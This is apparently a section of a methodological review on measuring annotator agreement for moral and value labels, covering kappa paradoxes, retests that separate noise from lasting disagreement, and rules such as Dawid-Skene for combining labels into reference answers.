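In extreme cases, kappa can fall to zero while annotators agree almost all the time. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of requests that would lead professionals to breach their codes of ethics. Three specialists rated how plausible each request was for the profession, and 98.2% of these ratings were the same label. Even the pair of specialists who agreed least gave the same rating about 95% of the time, but kappa was 0.000. The ratings concern the quality of the test items rather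 than values, but kappa is calculated the same way for any label.

Kappa can be 0 even when annotators agree on almost every item. If one annotator calls every request plausible and another calls 95% of them plausible, they agree on 95%. The agreement expected by chance is also 95%, so kappa is 0. This doesn't show that they were guessing, because the sample contains too few implausible requests to test whether they can recognise one.

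Anichkov and colleagues mainly used Gwet's AC1, a coefficient whose estimate of chance agreement shrinks when one label dominates. For Ana and Ben's rare value, AC1 would be 0.93, even higher than PABAK. In one of the project's comparisons between a model and the specialists, AC1 was 0.980 and kappa was 0.545. A team could pick whichever coefficient makes its data look better. To guard against this, Anichkov and colleagues chose AC1 before they had any annotations and reported kappa beside it.

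### Agreement in value datasets

Much of the evidence on how people label moral content comes from three collections based on Moral Foundations Theory. Skorski and Landowska, who used them for a Bayesian evaluation of language models, describe their size and the people who labelled them:

- The Twitter collection has 33,686 tweets and 128,454 annotations from 23 trained annotators.
- The Reddit collection has 17,885 comments and 61,226 annotations from six trained coders.
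- The news collection has 54,867 passages and 73,001 annotations from 654 crowdworkers.

They report agreement as PABAK. The row for any moral content combines the five foundations.

| Foundation | Reddit | Twitter | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctity | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Loyalty | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Authority | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Care | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Fairness | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
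| Any moral content | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

Because these are yes/no labels, the figures convert directly into raw agreement. Pairs of coders matched on 91.5% of judgements for sanctity on Reddit (0.83) and 66.5% for care in the news (0.33).

Reddit's PABAK of 0.83 for sanctity could reflect the coders' skill at recognising it or its scarcity. If two coders each saw sanctity in 5% of comments, but never in the same one, they would still match on 90% of comments, for a PABAK of 0.80. The low figures for the presence of any moral content on Twitter and Reddit are consistent with this effect. Moral content of any kind is more common than one particular kind, so annotators can't reach high agreement on that row just by answering "no". A disagreement about any of the five foundations can also become a disagreement about whether the text has moral content at all.

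The perfect score in the news column is an artefact, because the news data record only the foundations that annotators found. Nobody can distinguish a passage without moral content from one that an annotator left unlabelled. Skorski and Landowska warn that this makes the combined category unreliable. The news collection also averages only 1.3 annotations per passage, so at least two-thirds of the passages have no more than one. The agreement figures must come from the rest.

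The largest source for Schwartz's values is ValueEval. Its first 5,270 arguments come from *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022), which reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, averaged over the 54 values. *Task 4. ValueEval* (Kiesel, 2023) gives the same average for the enlarged dataset of 9,324 arguments, about half of which came from the earlier one.

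To control quality, Kiesel and colleagues first tried out annotators on a few tasks, rejected 5% of that work for ignoring the instructions, and chose 27 people to label most of the arguments. For each value, the form asked whether someone making the argument might justify it by saying "Because it is good to", followed by the value. Annotators took an average of 2 minutes 40 seconds per argument, or about three seconds per question. The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to the difficulty of judging 54 values at once, which led people to confuse some of them despite the descriptions. They suggest training future annotators on the arguments that caused the most disagreement.

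The average alpha of 0.49 gives each value equal weight, although some values are much more common than others. In the enlarged dataset, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues count "be just" in 24% of arguments but "have loyalty towards friends" in only 0.4%. Alphas based on a few dozen arguments therefore affect the average as much as those based on thousands. If two annotators each marked loyalty to friends in 0.4% of arguments, but never in the same one, they would match on 99.2% of arguments and have a kappa of about zero.

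*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* reports a much higher figure. Two annotators labelled each of Schwartz's ten values as endorsed, discouraged, neutrally discussed or not raised in a text. Cohen's kappa was 0.81 for these four labels and 0.75 for whether a value was present at all.

This drop comes from chance agreement, which is usually higher when there are fewer labels. Raw agreement on presence can't be lower than raw agreement on all four labels, because two annotators who choose the same label also agree on whether the value is present. Suppose a value is absent half the time and the three stances share the other half equally. Chance agreement is then 0.50 for presence and 0.33 for the four labels. If the annotators agree on presence in 88% of cases and never differ on the stance when both see the value, raw agreement is 88% on both tasks, but kappa is 0.76 for presence and 0.82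 for the four labels.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Converting ValueEval's 0.49, Reddit's 0.83 for sanctity and the 2026 study's 0.81 to a common scale can reverse their order, so the figures as reported don't show which data are best. Suppose two annotators reach an alpha of 0.49 on a value that each marks in 5% of texts. Their raw agreement must be about 0.95, which corresponds to a PABAK of 0.90, higher than the figure for any single foundation in the Twitter, Reddit or news data. If each marks the value in 25% of texts, the same alpha corresponds to a PABAK of about 0.62, and at 50% to 0.49. We would need to know how often each annotator used each label to tell whether the ValueEval annotators agreed more or less than the Reddit coders.

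Agreement in these studies would be hard to compare even if they all used the same coefficient. The Reddit coders had training, whereas the ValueEval annotators worked from short descriptions of 54 values. The two annotators in the 2026 study had ten values to consider. Some texts also state their values more plainly than others. Any of these differences could affect the coefficient, so a higher one does not show that the annotators read more carefully.

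Agreement scores are safer to compare when the texts, labels and coefficient stay the same, as in the hate speech experiment that varied only the instructions. Even then, an average can hide differences between annotators. In TenetBench, the three pairs of specialists who judged whether a model's answer breached a professional code reached AC1 values of 0.73, 0.81 and 0.84. Reporting all three shows that the result depends partly on which two people did the annotating.

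High agreement on a dataset also does not guarantee that the agreed labels are correct. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) shows this with a simple model in which annotators always agree on easy items and flip a coin on hard ones, so they agree on some hard items by chance. If two labels are equally common, kappa roughly equals the share of easy items.

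Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items and agree on 900, for a kappa of 0.8. Many researchers would consider that high and use the 900 agreed items to test models. But if the annotators disagreed on the other 100 only because both were guessing at random, they should also have matched by chance on about 100 of the items they agreed on. About 11% of the agreed items would then have arbitrary labels, with a 95% upper bound of 13.8%. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that with that much noise, two equally good algorithms could differ by up to 35 correct answers through luck alone.

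In their other example, five annotators label 1,000 items and all agree on 660. Kappa is only about 0.64, just below the 0.67 that many researchers treated as the minimum. However, five annotators flipping coins would rarely all agree, so at most 5% of the unanimous labels are likely to be arbitrary. The dataset with the lower kappa therefore has the cleaner agreed portion, but that portion leaves out the hardest third of the items. A model's score on the remaining 660 would be little evidence of how it handles texts that divide readers.

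### Predicting which arguments will divide annotators

An overall coefficient does not identify the texts that people disagree about. Homayounirad and colleagues tried to predict which ValueEval arguments these were from their wording. They used labels from the four annotators, out of 39, who had labelled the most arguments in common, and eight frequently marked values, including achievement, personal security and caring benevolence. They called an argument subjective if at least one annotator assigned it a different set of values from the others. In the experiments, they applied this test to each value separately.

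The researchers compared two ways to predict which arguments would divide annotators. In the first, they trained a model directly on examples of arguments that had or hadn't divided the annotators. In the second, they used models to predict each annotator's label for an argument and inferred disagreement when the predictions differed. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged arguments that were divisive) and recall (the share of divisive arguments that the model flagged).

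| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Direct prediction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 |
| Direct prediction, BERT | 0.70 |
| Inference from predicted labels, best version | 0.36 |
| Random guessing | 0.51 |

Inferring disagreement is hard partly because mistakes accumulate. If a model predicted each of four annotators' labels correctly 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all four right for only 66% of arguments. The best version, with a separate model for each annotator, found only 40% of the divisive cases.

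The comparison with random guessing needs some caution, though. A guesser's precision should match the share of divisive arguments in the data, which varied from value to value. But the guesser's precision averaged 0.53, and its F1 had almost no relation to how divisive a value was, which suggests that it was tested on about equal numbers of divisive and undisputed arguments. Homayounirad and colleagues balanced the data for direct prediction by paraphrasing arguments from the smaller class, but they could not do so for the inference methods, so the test may have been harder for those methods. On balanced data, flagging every argument as divisive would give an F1 of 0.67, so 0.80 is still an improvement, but a smaller one than the comparison with 0.51 implies.

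Their definition of a subjective argument is also very sensitive to accidental errors. If four annotators interpreted every argument identically but answered 5% of the yes/no questions wrongly, about 19% of arguments would look subjective for any one value, and 81% would look subjective for at least one of the eight values.

Agreement on individual values also depends on the measure. Homayounirad and colleagues describe achievement as more subjective than universalism, and suggest this is because achievement concerns personal goals while universalism rests on widely shared principles. However, they describe agreement on both values as only "fair" by Fleiss' kappa. Agreement on universalism may have been only fair by this measure because it had the fewest labels of the eight values, 1,669 compared with 3,613 for caring benevolence. As in Ana and Ben's search for tradition, annotators can disagree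 about few texts in total but still disagree about many of the texts where at least one of them saw the value.

Researchers could use predictions like these to collect extra labels for arguments likely to be divisive, and moderators of public debates could use them to decide when to ask participants what they meant. But an accurate prediction does not explain why annotators disagree. They may make more mistakes when an argument is long or confusing, and they may sincerely differ when it appeals to several values. A model could learn to recognise both kinds of disagreement without distinguishing between them.

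### Why people differ

Agreement coefficients have the same limitation, because researchers calculate them only from the labels people gave. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman treat disagreements as coin flips. They had some grounds for this, because annotators in their earlier work on metaphor withdrew some of their labels when they revisited them four to eight weeks later. But the coin flips are still an assumption, which researchers can't test with kappa.

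Ana and Ben both marked two of the 100 texts for tradition, each marked three others alone, and neither marked the remaining 92. Raw agreement is 0.94, kappa 0.37 and PABAK 0.88, whatever caused the disagreements. There are at least two possible causes. Perhaps both annotators were in a hurry, and each missed three texts that the other noticed. If they labelled the same texts again, they would probably disagree about different ones. Or perhaps Ana counts family recipes as tradition and Ben does not, while Ben counts national anthems and Ana does not. They would then disagree about the same six texts every time.

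## Separating noise from lasting differences in reading

Two hypothetical populations of annotators answer "yes" or "no" to whether a text expresses tradition. In the slipping population, everyone thinks it does, but each person accidentally answers "no" 20% of the time. In the divided population, 80% of people think it does and always answer "yes", while the other 20% think it doesn't and always answer "no". In both populations, two people drawn at random agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The soft label is also the same, so no coefficient calculated from one round of labels on this text can distinguish the two populations.

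A second round of labeling can tell the two populations apart. Suppose everyone labels the text again after forgetting their first answer. In the slipping population, a person's two answers match only 68% of the time, because each answer is a fresh chance to slip. In the divided population, they always match. This difference matters when judging a model that answers "no", because everyone in the slipping population would call that answer a mistake, while a fifth of the divided population would stand by it.

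Real annotators presumably slip sometimes and also have lasting differences in how they read. To estimate how much of each is present, researchers can divide how often people disagree with themselves by how often they disagree with one another. This ratio is 0.32 / 0.32, or 100%, for the slipping population and 0 / 0.32, or 0%, for the divided one. For a mixed population, it is the share of disagreement that comes from unstable answers, provided people don't remember their first answers or change their minds between rounds.

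### Labelling the same texts twice

Researchers in language technology rarely have the same annotators label the same items twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. More than half of these were about machine translation. Most repeated the items within a single session, when people may simply remember their earlier answers. Two varied the interval, and in both, people became less consistent as it grew.

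Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own retest with a two-week gap, using texts chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled 50 texts for each of four tasks. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the division described above to their averages.

| Task | Agreement with others | Agreement with oneself | Unstable share of disagreement |
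|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 77% |

Roughly three-quarters of the disagreement on these contested texts was of the kind that people also have with their own earlier answers. Logical inference had the largest share of lasting disagreement, although many researchers think of it as objective and of offensiveness as subjective. The percentages may not carry over to other datasets, because they come from so few people and such unusual texts, but they are evidence against treating all disagreement on a "subjective" task as a difference of perspective.

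Abercrombie and colleagues also hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to explain each disagreement. If annotators disagreed with one another but each gave the same answer on a retest, the text would be subjective. If their own answers also changed, the text would be ambiguous or the annotators careless. Two experienced researchers then sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. They agreed little with each other (kappas between 0.02 and 0.47), and their final categories had no significant relation to either kind of agreement. A retest can therefore measure how stable the answers are, but it has not yet been shown to explain why they are unstable.

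The value datasets discussed so far do not appear to include retests. Chetvergov and colleagues collected their two labels per text from different people, and Epstein and colleagues used a median of six raters per post. This is a serious gap, and filling it would take fairly little extra labelling. If each of the 12 annotators in the Russian study had relabelled 25 texts after a few weeks, the total would have risen from 2,000 labels to 2,300. Pairs of annotators in that study disagreed on 37.6% of texts. If annotators had changed their own labels on 30% of texts in the retest, unstable answers would have accounted for about 80% of the disagreement. If they had changed 10%, unstable answers would have accounted for 27%, and most of the disagreement would have been lasting.

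### What changes between two readings

The closest studies of 2025 and 2026 concern neighbouring tasks, and they suggest that a changed answer is often more than a random error. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label the causal function of each with one of seven categories, then repeat the task months later. The reader divided the texts in much the same places both times but labelled the segments differently in every myth. The changes followed a pattern, with much the same sequence of functions in both runs but offset by one step. One reader is little evidence, but someone labelling values could easily do the same, noticing the same motive both times but labelling it, for example, conformity the first time and tradition the second.

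Annotators may also learn from the work. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares how people labelled techniques of social influence in the same texts before and after their main stint of annotation. Since a text could contain several techniques, the researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha with a distance based on Jaccard overlap. The same measure would suit value labels where annotators tick every value they see. An annotator who marked security and tradition the first time and only security the second time would count as half consistent instead of wholly inconsistent.

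The choice of texts for a retest can also mislead. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Each annotator's new scores correlated only moderately with their old ones, and less than with the other annotator's new scores (0.678). The selection of texts may have contributed to this apparent convergence on a common standard, since the set included some picked because their first scores were far apart. Such texts have unusually many first-round slips, so the new scores would agree better even if neither annotator's standard had changed. To avoid this, researchers can retest a random sample, or texts that other people disagreed about, as Abercrombie and colleagues did.

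In the largest recent retest of moral judgement, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The task tests which consideration people think should take priority, not which value they think a text expresses. The researchers analysed 404 participants who completed at least three sessions within two weeks. Six of the 60 comparisons in each session recurred in every session, twice each time, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled so that people would not recognise the repeats. On average, participants changed their answer to the same comparison about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs.

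Some of these people seemed to answer at random on the hard cases. Others had simplified their decision rule over the sessions, for example by considering fewer features. Keswani and colleagues argue that AI developers should ignore changes due to fatigue but respect changes due to reflection, and that developers cannot tell the two apart from choices alone. The same problem arises with value labels. An annotator who rereads Schwartz's definition of achievement and corrects an earlier label has a good reason for the change, so the newer label deserves more weight.

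Annotators can also give inconsistent answers without changing their minds. Ben, who saw both universalism and achievement in the multi-party argument, might choose one on Monday and the other on Thursday if the form allows only one answer. A retest would record this as instability, although he would have ticked both values each time if allowed. When researchers retest a forced choice, it would help to let annotators mark every acceptable value in at least one round.

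### Correcting the spread of labels

Once researchers know how often people contradict themselves, they can estimate how the labels would have divided if nobody had made a mistake. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for this. It defines a person's primary label as the one the person would give most often if they labelled the same item attentively many times, without remembering earlier answers.

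The calculation starts with r, the rate at which people give different answers to the same yes/no question on two occasions. Suppose that people depart from their primary label with probability p. Two answers match if both are primary, which has probability (1 − p)², or if both are departures, which has probability p². Therefore:

r = 1 − (1 − p)² − p² = 2p − 2p²

Solving for p gives the flip probability:

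p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

For the slipping population, r is 0.32 and the formula gives p = 0.2, as it should. The next step uses p to correct the observed split. Random flips always push a split towards 50/50, because the larger side has more votes to lose. To undo this for a yes/no question, Gordon and colleagues calculate:

corrected share = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

They set any negative result to zero. The table shows the formula applied to a text on which 60% of annotators answered "yes" and 40% "no".

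| Self-disagreement r | Flip probability p | Corrected split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60/40 |
| 0.18 | 0.10 | 62.5/37.5 |
| 0.42 | 0.30 | 75/25 |
| 0.48 | 0.40 | 100/0 |

In the last row, annotators disagree with their own earlier answers exactly as often as two random annotators disagree with each other (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48), so none of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between them.

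As r approaches that point, small errors in r greatly change the corrected split. If researchers observe an r of 0.42 in 100 retests, the 95% interval runs from about 0.32 to 0.52, and the corrected split could be anything from 67/33 to unanimity. With 1,000 retests, the range narrows to between 71/29 and 82/18.

Hardly any dataset has 1,000 retests of one text, so Gordon and colleagues pooled texts with similar splits. In their main example, 4 to 10 people had labelled each of 1.8 million online comments as toxic or not, and the data included 100,696 repeated labels. They sorted the comments into 20 groups by how the votes divided and calculated r for each group. Where 55% to 60% of the votes went one way, r was 0.291, so p was 0.176, which corrects a 60/40 split to about 65/35. They then drew ten primary labels per comment from the corrected split and scored a model's single answer against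 each.

Because the method pools texts, it estimates how much of the disagreement in a dataset is noise but does not identify the noisy texts. Two texts with a 60/40 split receive the same correction even if one confused everybody and the other divided readers into two groups with lasting differences in interpretation.

### Estimating flips without retests

For datasets with no repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues approximate p. A program that predicted each person's primary labels perfectly would get only the flips wrong, so its error rate would equal p. In its place, they use singular value decomposition, a technique from recommender systems that looks for patterns in a table of texts and annotators and predicts each person's labels partly from those of people with similar habits.

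Real predictors make mistakes, which inflate the estimate. On the toxic comments, retests gave an average p of 0.122, while the decomposition gave 0.222 on labels held out of training. Gordon and colleagues therefore use its error on the labels it was trained on, which is normally bad practice. This gave 0.163. In a dataset of web pages rated for adult content, even this version gave 0.226, compared with 0.054 from retests.

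Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition handles a stable opinion badly if no group of other annotators shares it. Ana consistently counts family recipes as tradition, but unless several others do too, her labels would look like mistakes, and the method would treat a lasting difference as noise. Value datasets without retests could use this method for a rough estimate, but the estimate would probably overstate the noise.

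### The toxicity result

Gordon and colleagues' best-known finding, from 2021, concerns toxic comments, not values. They measured performance by ROC AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of toxic above non-toxic comments. The best published model for the task scored 0.95 against majority labels. After the correction, even an oracle that always gave the majority answer scored 0.73 against individual people's primary labels. A model they trained fell from 0.973 to 0.726.

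Removing the estimated flips raised the oracle's score only from 0.70 to 0.73, so by this estimate most of the shortfall came from lasting disagreement. The oracle's accuracy was 99.7% on a task with clearer answers, deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses. The toxicity score therefore reflects how people judge toxic comments, not a penalty that the method imposes on every task.

To check the correction, the researchers found 2,662 cases in which one person had labelled the same comment at least three times, and treated that person's most frequent answer as the primary label. Compared with using the raw labels, the correction moved the oracle's accuracy 27% closer to the value calculated from these primary labels and its ROC AUC 36% closer, but most of the gap remained.

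The method needs extra care with values because it assumes that flips land on every other label equally often. In the multi-party argument, the votes are 50% for universalism, 30% for achievement and 20% for security. If p is 0.3 and flips are spread evenly over the nine other values, the correction barely changes these shares, giving about 52%, 30% and 19%. But if people flip only between universalism and achievement, the true shares would be 65%, 15% and 20%. Flips between related values are surely more common than flips between unrelated ones, so correcting a ten-way choice requires retests that show which values people confuse. Asking a separate yes/no question about each value avoids this problem.

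### Lasting mistakes

Even the yes/no version assumes that people are as likely to slip from "yes" to "no" as from "no" to "yes", which may not be true of people annotating moral content. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) merges the Twitter, Reddit and news collections and assigns a moral foundation to a text if even one annotator marked it. The researchers reason that people label by moral intuition and are therefore more likely to overlook a foundation than to mark one that isn't there.

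Suppose they are right, and everybody would see tradition in a text if someone pointed it out, but each person notices it unaided only 40% of the time. The votes then split 40/60, r is 0.48, and the correction returns a unanimous "no", which is wrong. The formula correctly recovers the answer each person would give most often, but that answer can be a mistake.

A retest cannot reveal a mistake that an annotator makes every time. If Ben believes that "achievement" covers any kind of improvement, he will apply it to the multi-party argument each time and be perfectly consistent. Under prescriptive annotation he is still wrong, because Schwartz defines achievement as personal success. Differences between languages can have the same effect. Fleisig and colleagues mention image labellers in Venezuela who appeared to make errors because some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects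 from their English translations. The names of values must be at least as hard to translate as the names of objects.

Annotators' habits in filling in forms also cause lasting differences. If two annotators differ only in how clearly a text must express a value before they tick it, their disagreement isn't evidence of what either noticed in the text.

Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, give a rough idea of how large such habits are. They used the Twitter collection of moral foundations to train models to predict whether a given annotator would mark a foundation as upheld, violated or absent. The table shows F1 on unseen tweets, averaged over the three answers, and the points gained from each of two successive additions.

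| Foundation | F1 from the text alone | Gain from a fixed tendency per annotator | Further gain from a full model of each annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 57.3 | +7.3 | +6.7 |
| Care | 67.4 | +2.8 | +4.9 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | +1.4 | +3.8 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | +2.2 | +5.7 |
| Purity | 56.3 | +6.4 | +10.2 |

Together, the two additions raise the average F1 from 62.6 to 72.8. About 40% of that gain comes from the fixed tendency, which gives each annotator three numbers, one for each answer, that are the same for every tweet. These numbers can capture how readily someone ticks "absent", but not what that person sees in a particular tweet. The other 60% comes from allowing annotators to differ in how they respond to particular content, as they would if they read some tweets differently.

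The gain, like the personal predictions of Epstein and colleagues, is good evidence of lasting differences between annotators. The split into 40% and 60% is less certain. Many annotators never labelled any of the same tweets, so some of what looks like a personal tendency may reflect the topics each person worked on. A more detailed model of each person could also capture more complex habits, such as marking loyalty whenever a tweet mentions soldiers.

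### Asking annotators to defend their labels

Annotators' explanations can reveal mistakes that the annotators would repeat on every retest. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used explanations to look for mistakes in language inference, a task in which annotators decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in total. At least a month later, the same four read all the explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each made sense for its label.

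Four annotators read a passage reporting that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, then judged the statement that inserts can cost as much as $5. One answered that the statement follows, apparently after misreading the price. All four later rejected this explanation, including the one who gave it. Two answered "neither" because the passage gives no maximum price, and all four accepted this. The fourth answered "contradiction" because the passage mentions cents, not dollars. Two of the others found this sensible, but the annotator who gave that explanation no longer did.

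Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who gave it stands by their explanation. By this rule both "follows" and "contradiction" were errors, even though half the group accepted "contradiction". The table shows what remained after each kind of check. It counts a label once per item, even if several people gave it, and reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

| Labels kept | Different labels on the 500 items | Agreement |
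|---|---|---|
| All | 878 | 0.35 |
| Those whose authors stood by them | 749 | 0.50 |
| Those that most of the other annotators accepted | 642 | 0.69 |

About 15% of the labels were errors. After annotators withdrew them, the items still averaged 1.5 labels each, which means that much of the disagreement was not just carelessness. Agreement rose to 0.69, but this is weak evidence by itself because removing labels that colleagues reject is bound to increase agreement.

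Unpopular labels were not reliably wrong. The researchers ranked labels by how many of 100 crowdworkers had chosen them, and of the 100 least popular, their own authors judged only 35 to be errors. When the researchers instead ranked labels by how many colleagues accepted the explanations, the authors judged 47 of the lowest 100 to be errors. Reading the explanations evidently helps colleagues identify errors, but their judgement is still a poor substitute for asking the author.

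Unlike in a plain retest, annotators in the second round saw everyone else's explanations before they judged their own, so some may have been persuaded, and others may have defended a weak label because they recognised it as theirs. Persuasion can be an advantage for value labels. An annotator who labelled the multi-party argument "achievement" because fresh ideas make a country successful might withdraw the label after reading a colleague's remark that Schwartz means personal success. If the annotator keeps the label, researchers at least know which part of the definition is in dispute.

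Users of such data can easily lose this information. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, included the same 500 items in a competition on predicting annotator disagreement, but used only the first-round labels and explanations. The target distributions therefore still contained labels that the annotators themselves had withdrawn, and systems scored better if they predicted those labels too.

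### Dividing up the variance

Where many annotators have labelled many of the same texts, researchers can estimate several causes of disagreement together. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a method that psychologists and survey researchers have long used. They divide the variation in labels into four components:

- Text: some texts are hard for everybody.
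- Annotator: some people are stricter or less careful than others, whatever the text.
- Interaction: a particular person reads a particular kind of text in their own way, as when Ana sees tradition in recipes but not in anthems.
- Residual: the same person answers differently on another occasion.

To see what the components add, suppose that annotators label many texts and that about 80% of them answer "yes" for each text. At least three situations could produce this result, and in all of them random pairs of annotators agree about 68% of the time.

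| Who answers "no" | Agreement with oneself | Where the variance lies |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by accident, 20% of the time | 0.68 | residual |
| The same 20% of people on every text | 1.0 | annotator |
| A different fixed 20% of people on each text | 1.0 | interaction |

One round of labels is enough to identify the middle row, because some pairs of annotators would always agree and others never would. Distinguishing the top row from the bottom row requires annotators to label the same texts again. With one label per person per text, a statistical model cannot separate the interaction from the residual, so its estimate mixes the personal readings that perspectivists want to keep with the slips that everybody wants to remove.

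Chew and colleagues tried the approach on Weber-Genzel and colleagues' data. Whether errors varied more by text or by annotator depended on how they defined an error. When they defined it as a departure from the consensus, texts varied more than annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale. Annotators varied more, at 1.19 compared with 0.05 for texts, when an error meant a label that its own annotator later rejected. Annotators were also less likely to reject their labels on ambiguous items, with odds about a third lower than on other items, which suggests that they chose many of these labels deliberately.

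Chew and colleagues then modelled who accepted whose explanations. Of the variance the model attributed to its four sources, about 49% came from how strict the judges were, 40% from the items, 10% from particular pairings of author and judge, and 1% from who wrote the explanation. They conclude that the view that each annotator has a separate truth fits the data better than the view that all annotators share one.

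That conclusion seems too strong. The largest component is strictness, which may be a habit like ticking few boxes. The pairings are better evidence of shared readings, but in 4 of the 16 people judged their own work, and some of that 10% may be leniency towards it. Estimates of how much people vary are also unreliable with only four people. Chew and colleagues warn that two annotators may agree because they share a crude shortcut, such as looking for words that the two sentences have in common, or because they learned from the same examples. They add that they had only this dataset to work with because datasets with repeated judgements and overlapping annotators are rare.

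### Checking labels against what is known about annotators

If annotators' labels correlate with some independent fact about them, chance slips are unlikely to explain their disagreement. Kraus and Kroll illustrate this with judgments of whether a sentence is evaluative religious speech. They expect annotators to agree that "Easter is a Christian holiday" is not, but to disagree about a sentence about suffering men that ends with "Bless them!" They also predict that this disagreement will correlate with where annotators come from and other aspects of their background. If it did, researchers would have evidence of a lasting difference without asking anyone to label the same sentence twice.

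*NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model that estimates annotators' competence while allowing groups of annotators to have different true answers. Older models treat any departure from a single presumed true answer as a sign of incompetence. In tests on artificial and real data, NUTMEG recovered the groups' separate labels and reduced the influence of spam. Researchers studying values could form the groups from a questionnaire about annotators' own values, which partly predict the labels they give.

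A group pattern can show that a disagreement is more than noise, but a lasting difference can also exist without one. Ana, for example, may read recipes consistently in a way that matches no demographic profile. A pattern also doesn't show that both readings are sound. If everyone who saw achievement in the multi-party argument had learned the task from the same faulty example, their labels would follow a group just as closely as if they shared an outlook.

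## Turning several labels into one reference answer

Most evaluations score a model against a single answer per text, so researchers need a rule for combining labels that conflict. The choice of rule can reverse a study's conclusion. In 2025, two researchers reported that language models overlook moral content, then changed their rule and reported in a second paper that the models notice far more of it than people do.

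### Four ways to combine labels

Homayounirad and colleagues note that builders of value datasets usually take a majority vote or have annotators discuss a text until they agree. Researchers who study moral foundations often count a foundation as present if any annotator marked it. They can also use the Dawid-Skene model, which estimates each annotator's error rates together with the true labels. Each of these methods assumes something about how annotators make mistakes and discards someone's interpretation of the text.

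| Rule | Assumption | Whose reading disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | most annotators are right about each text | the minority, including a lone reader who noticed a subtle appeal |
| Present if anyone marked it | people overlook values but rarely imagine them | everyone who read the text carefully and saw nothing |
| Discussion to consensus | the better argument wins | people who give way to confident or senior colleagues |
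| Dawid-Skene | each text has one true answer, and annotators err independently | people whose lasting reading departs from the general pattern |

Ana consistently counts family recipes as tradition, but her colleagues do not. A majority vote drops her label, while the any-mark rule lets it override everyone else's. In a discussion, the outcome depends on how well she argues, and a dataset that stores only the agreed label doesn't show whether she changed her mind or gave up. Dawid-Skene treats her recipe labels as false positives and then gives her "yes" less weight on other texts too.

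The any-mark rule also gets looser as more people annotate a text. If each annotator falsely marks a value on 5% of the texts that lack it, three annotators will produce at least one false mark on 14% of those texts, and eight annotators on 34%. Ren and colleagues count between three and eight annotations per tweet in the Twitter collection of moral foundations, so under this rule a tweet's label depends partly on how many people annotated it.

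### One vote out of three

Suppose a value is present in 30% of texts. Each of three annotators marks it in half of the texts where it is present and in 5% of the texts where it is absent. If only one annotator marks the value in a given text, the majority label is "absent".

Dawid-Skene compares the two ways in which this vote could have come about:

- The value is present and exactly one annotator noticed it: 0.30 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.1125
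- The value is absent and exactly one annotator marked it falsely: 0.70 × 3 × 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0948

The probability that the value is present is therefore 0.1125 / (0.1125 + 0.0948), or about 54%. A "yes" from an annotator who rarely marks a value that is absent is much stronger evidence than a "no" from one who misses half of all cases. The same calculation works for the other possible votes.

| Annotators who say yes | Share of all texts | Majority vote | Any-mark rule | Probability of presence |
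|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.8% | absent | absent | 6% |
| 1 | 20.7% | absent | present | 54% |
| 2 | 11.7% | present | present | 96% |
| 3 | 3.8% | present | present | over 99% |

The 54% is sensitive to the assumed rates. If annotators marked the value in 10% of the texts that lack it, instead of 5%, the probability would fall to 40% and Dawid-Skene would return the majority's answer. The same would happen if the value were present in only 20% of texts. Researchers can keep the probability as a soft label instead of rounding it, but it then measures uncertainty about a single true answer, not the share of readers who saw the value.

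The rule also affects which errors a model appears to make. In this example, even a model that always gave the true answer would appear to make mistakes. If it were scored against majority labels, it would appear to mark the value falsely in 18% of the texts labelled "absent", because the majority overlooks half of the real cases. If it were scored against any-mark labels, it would appear to miss the value in 28% of the texts labelled "present", because many of those labels come from one person's false mark.

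### Estimating errors without knowing the truth

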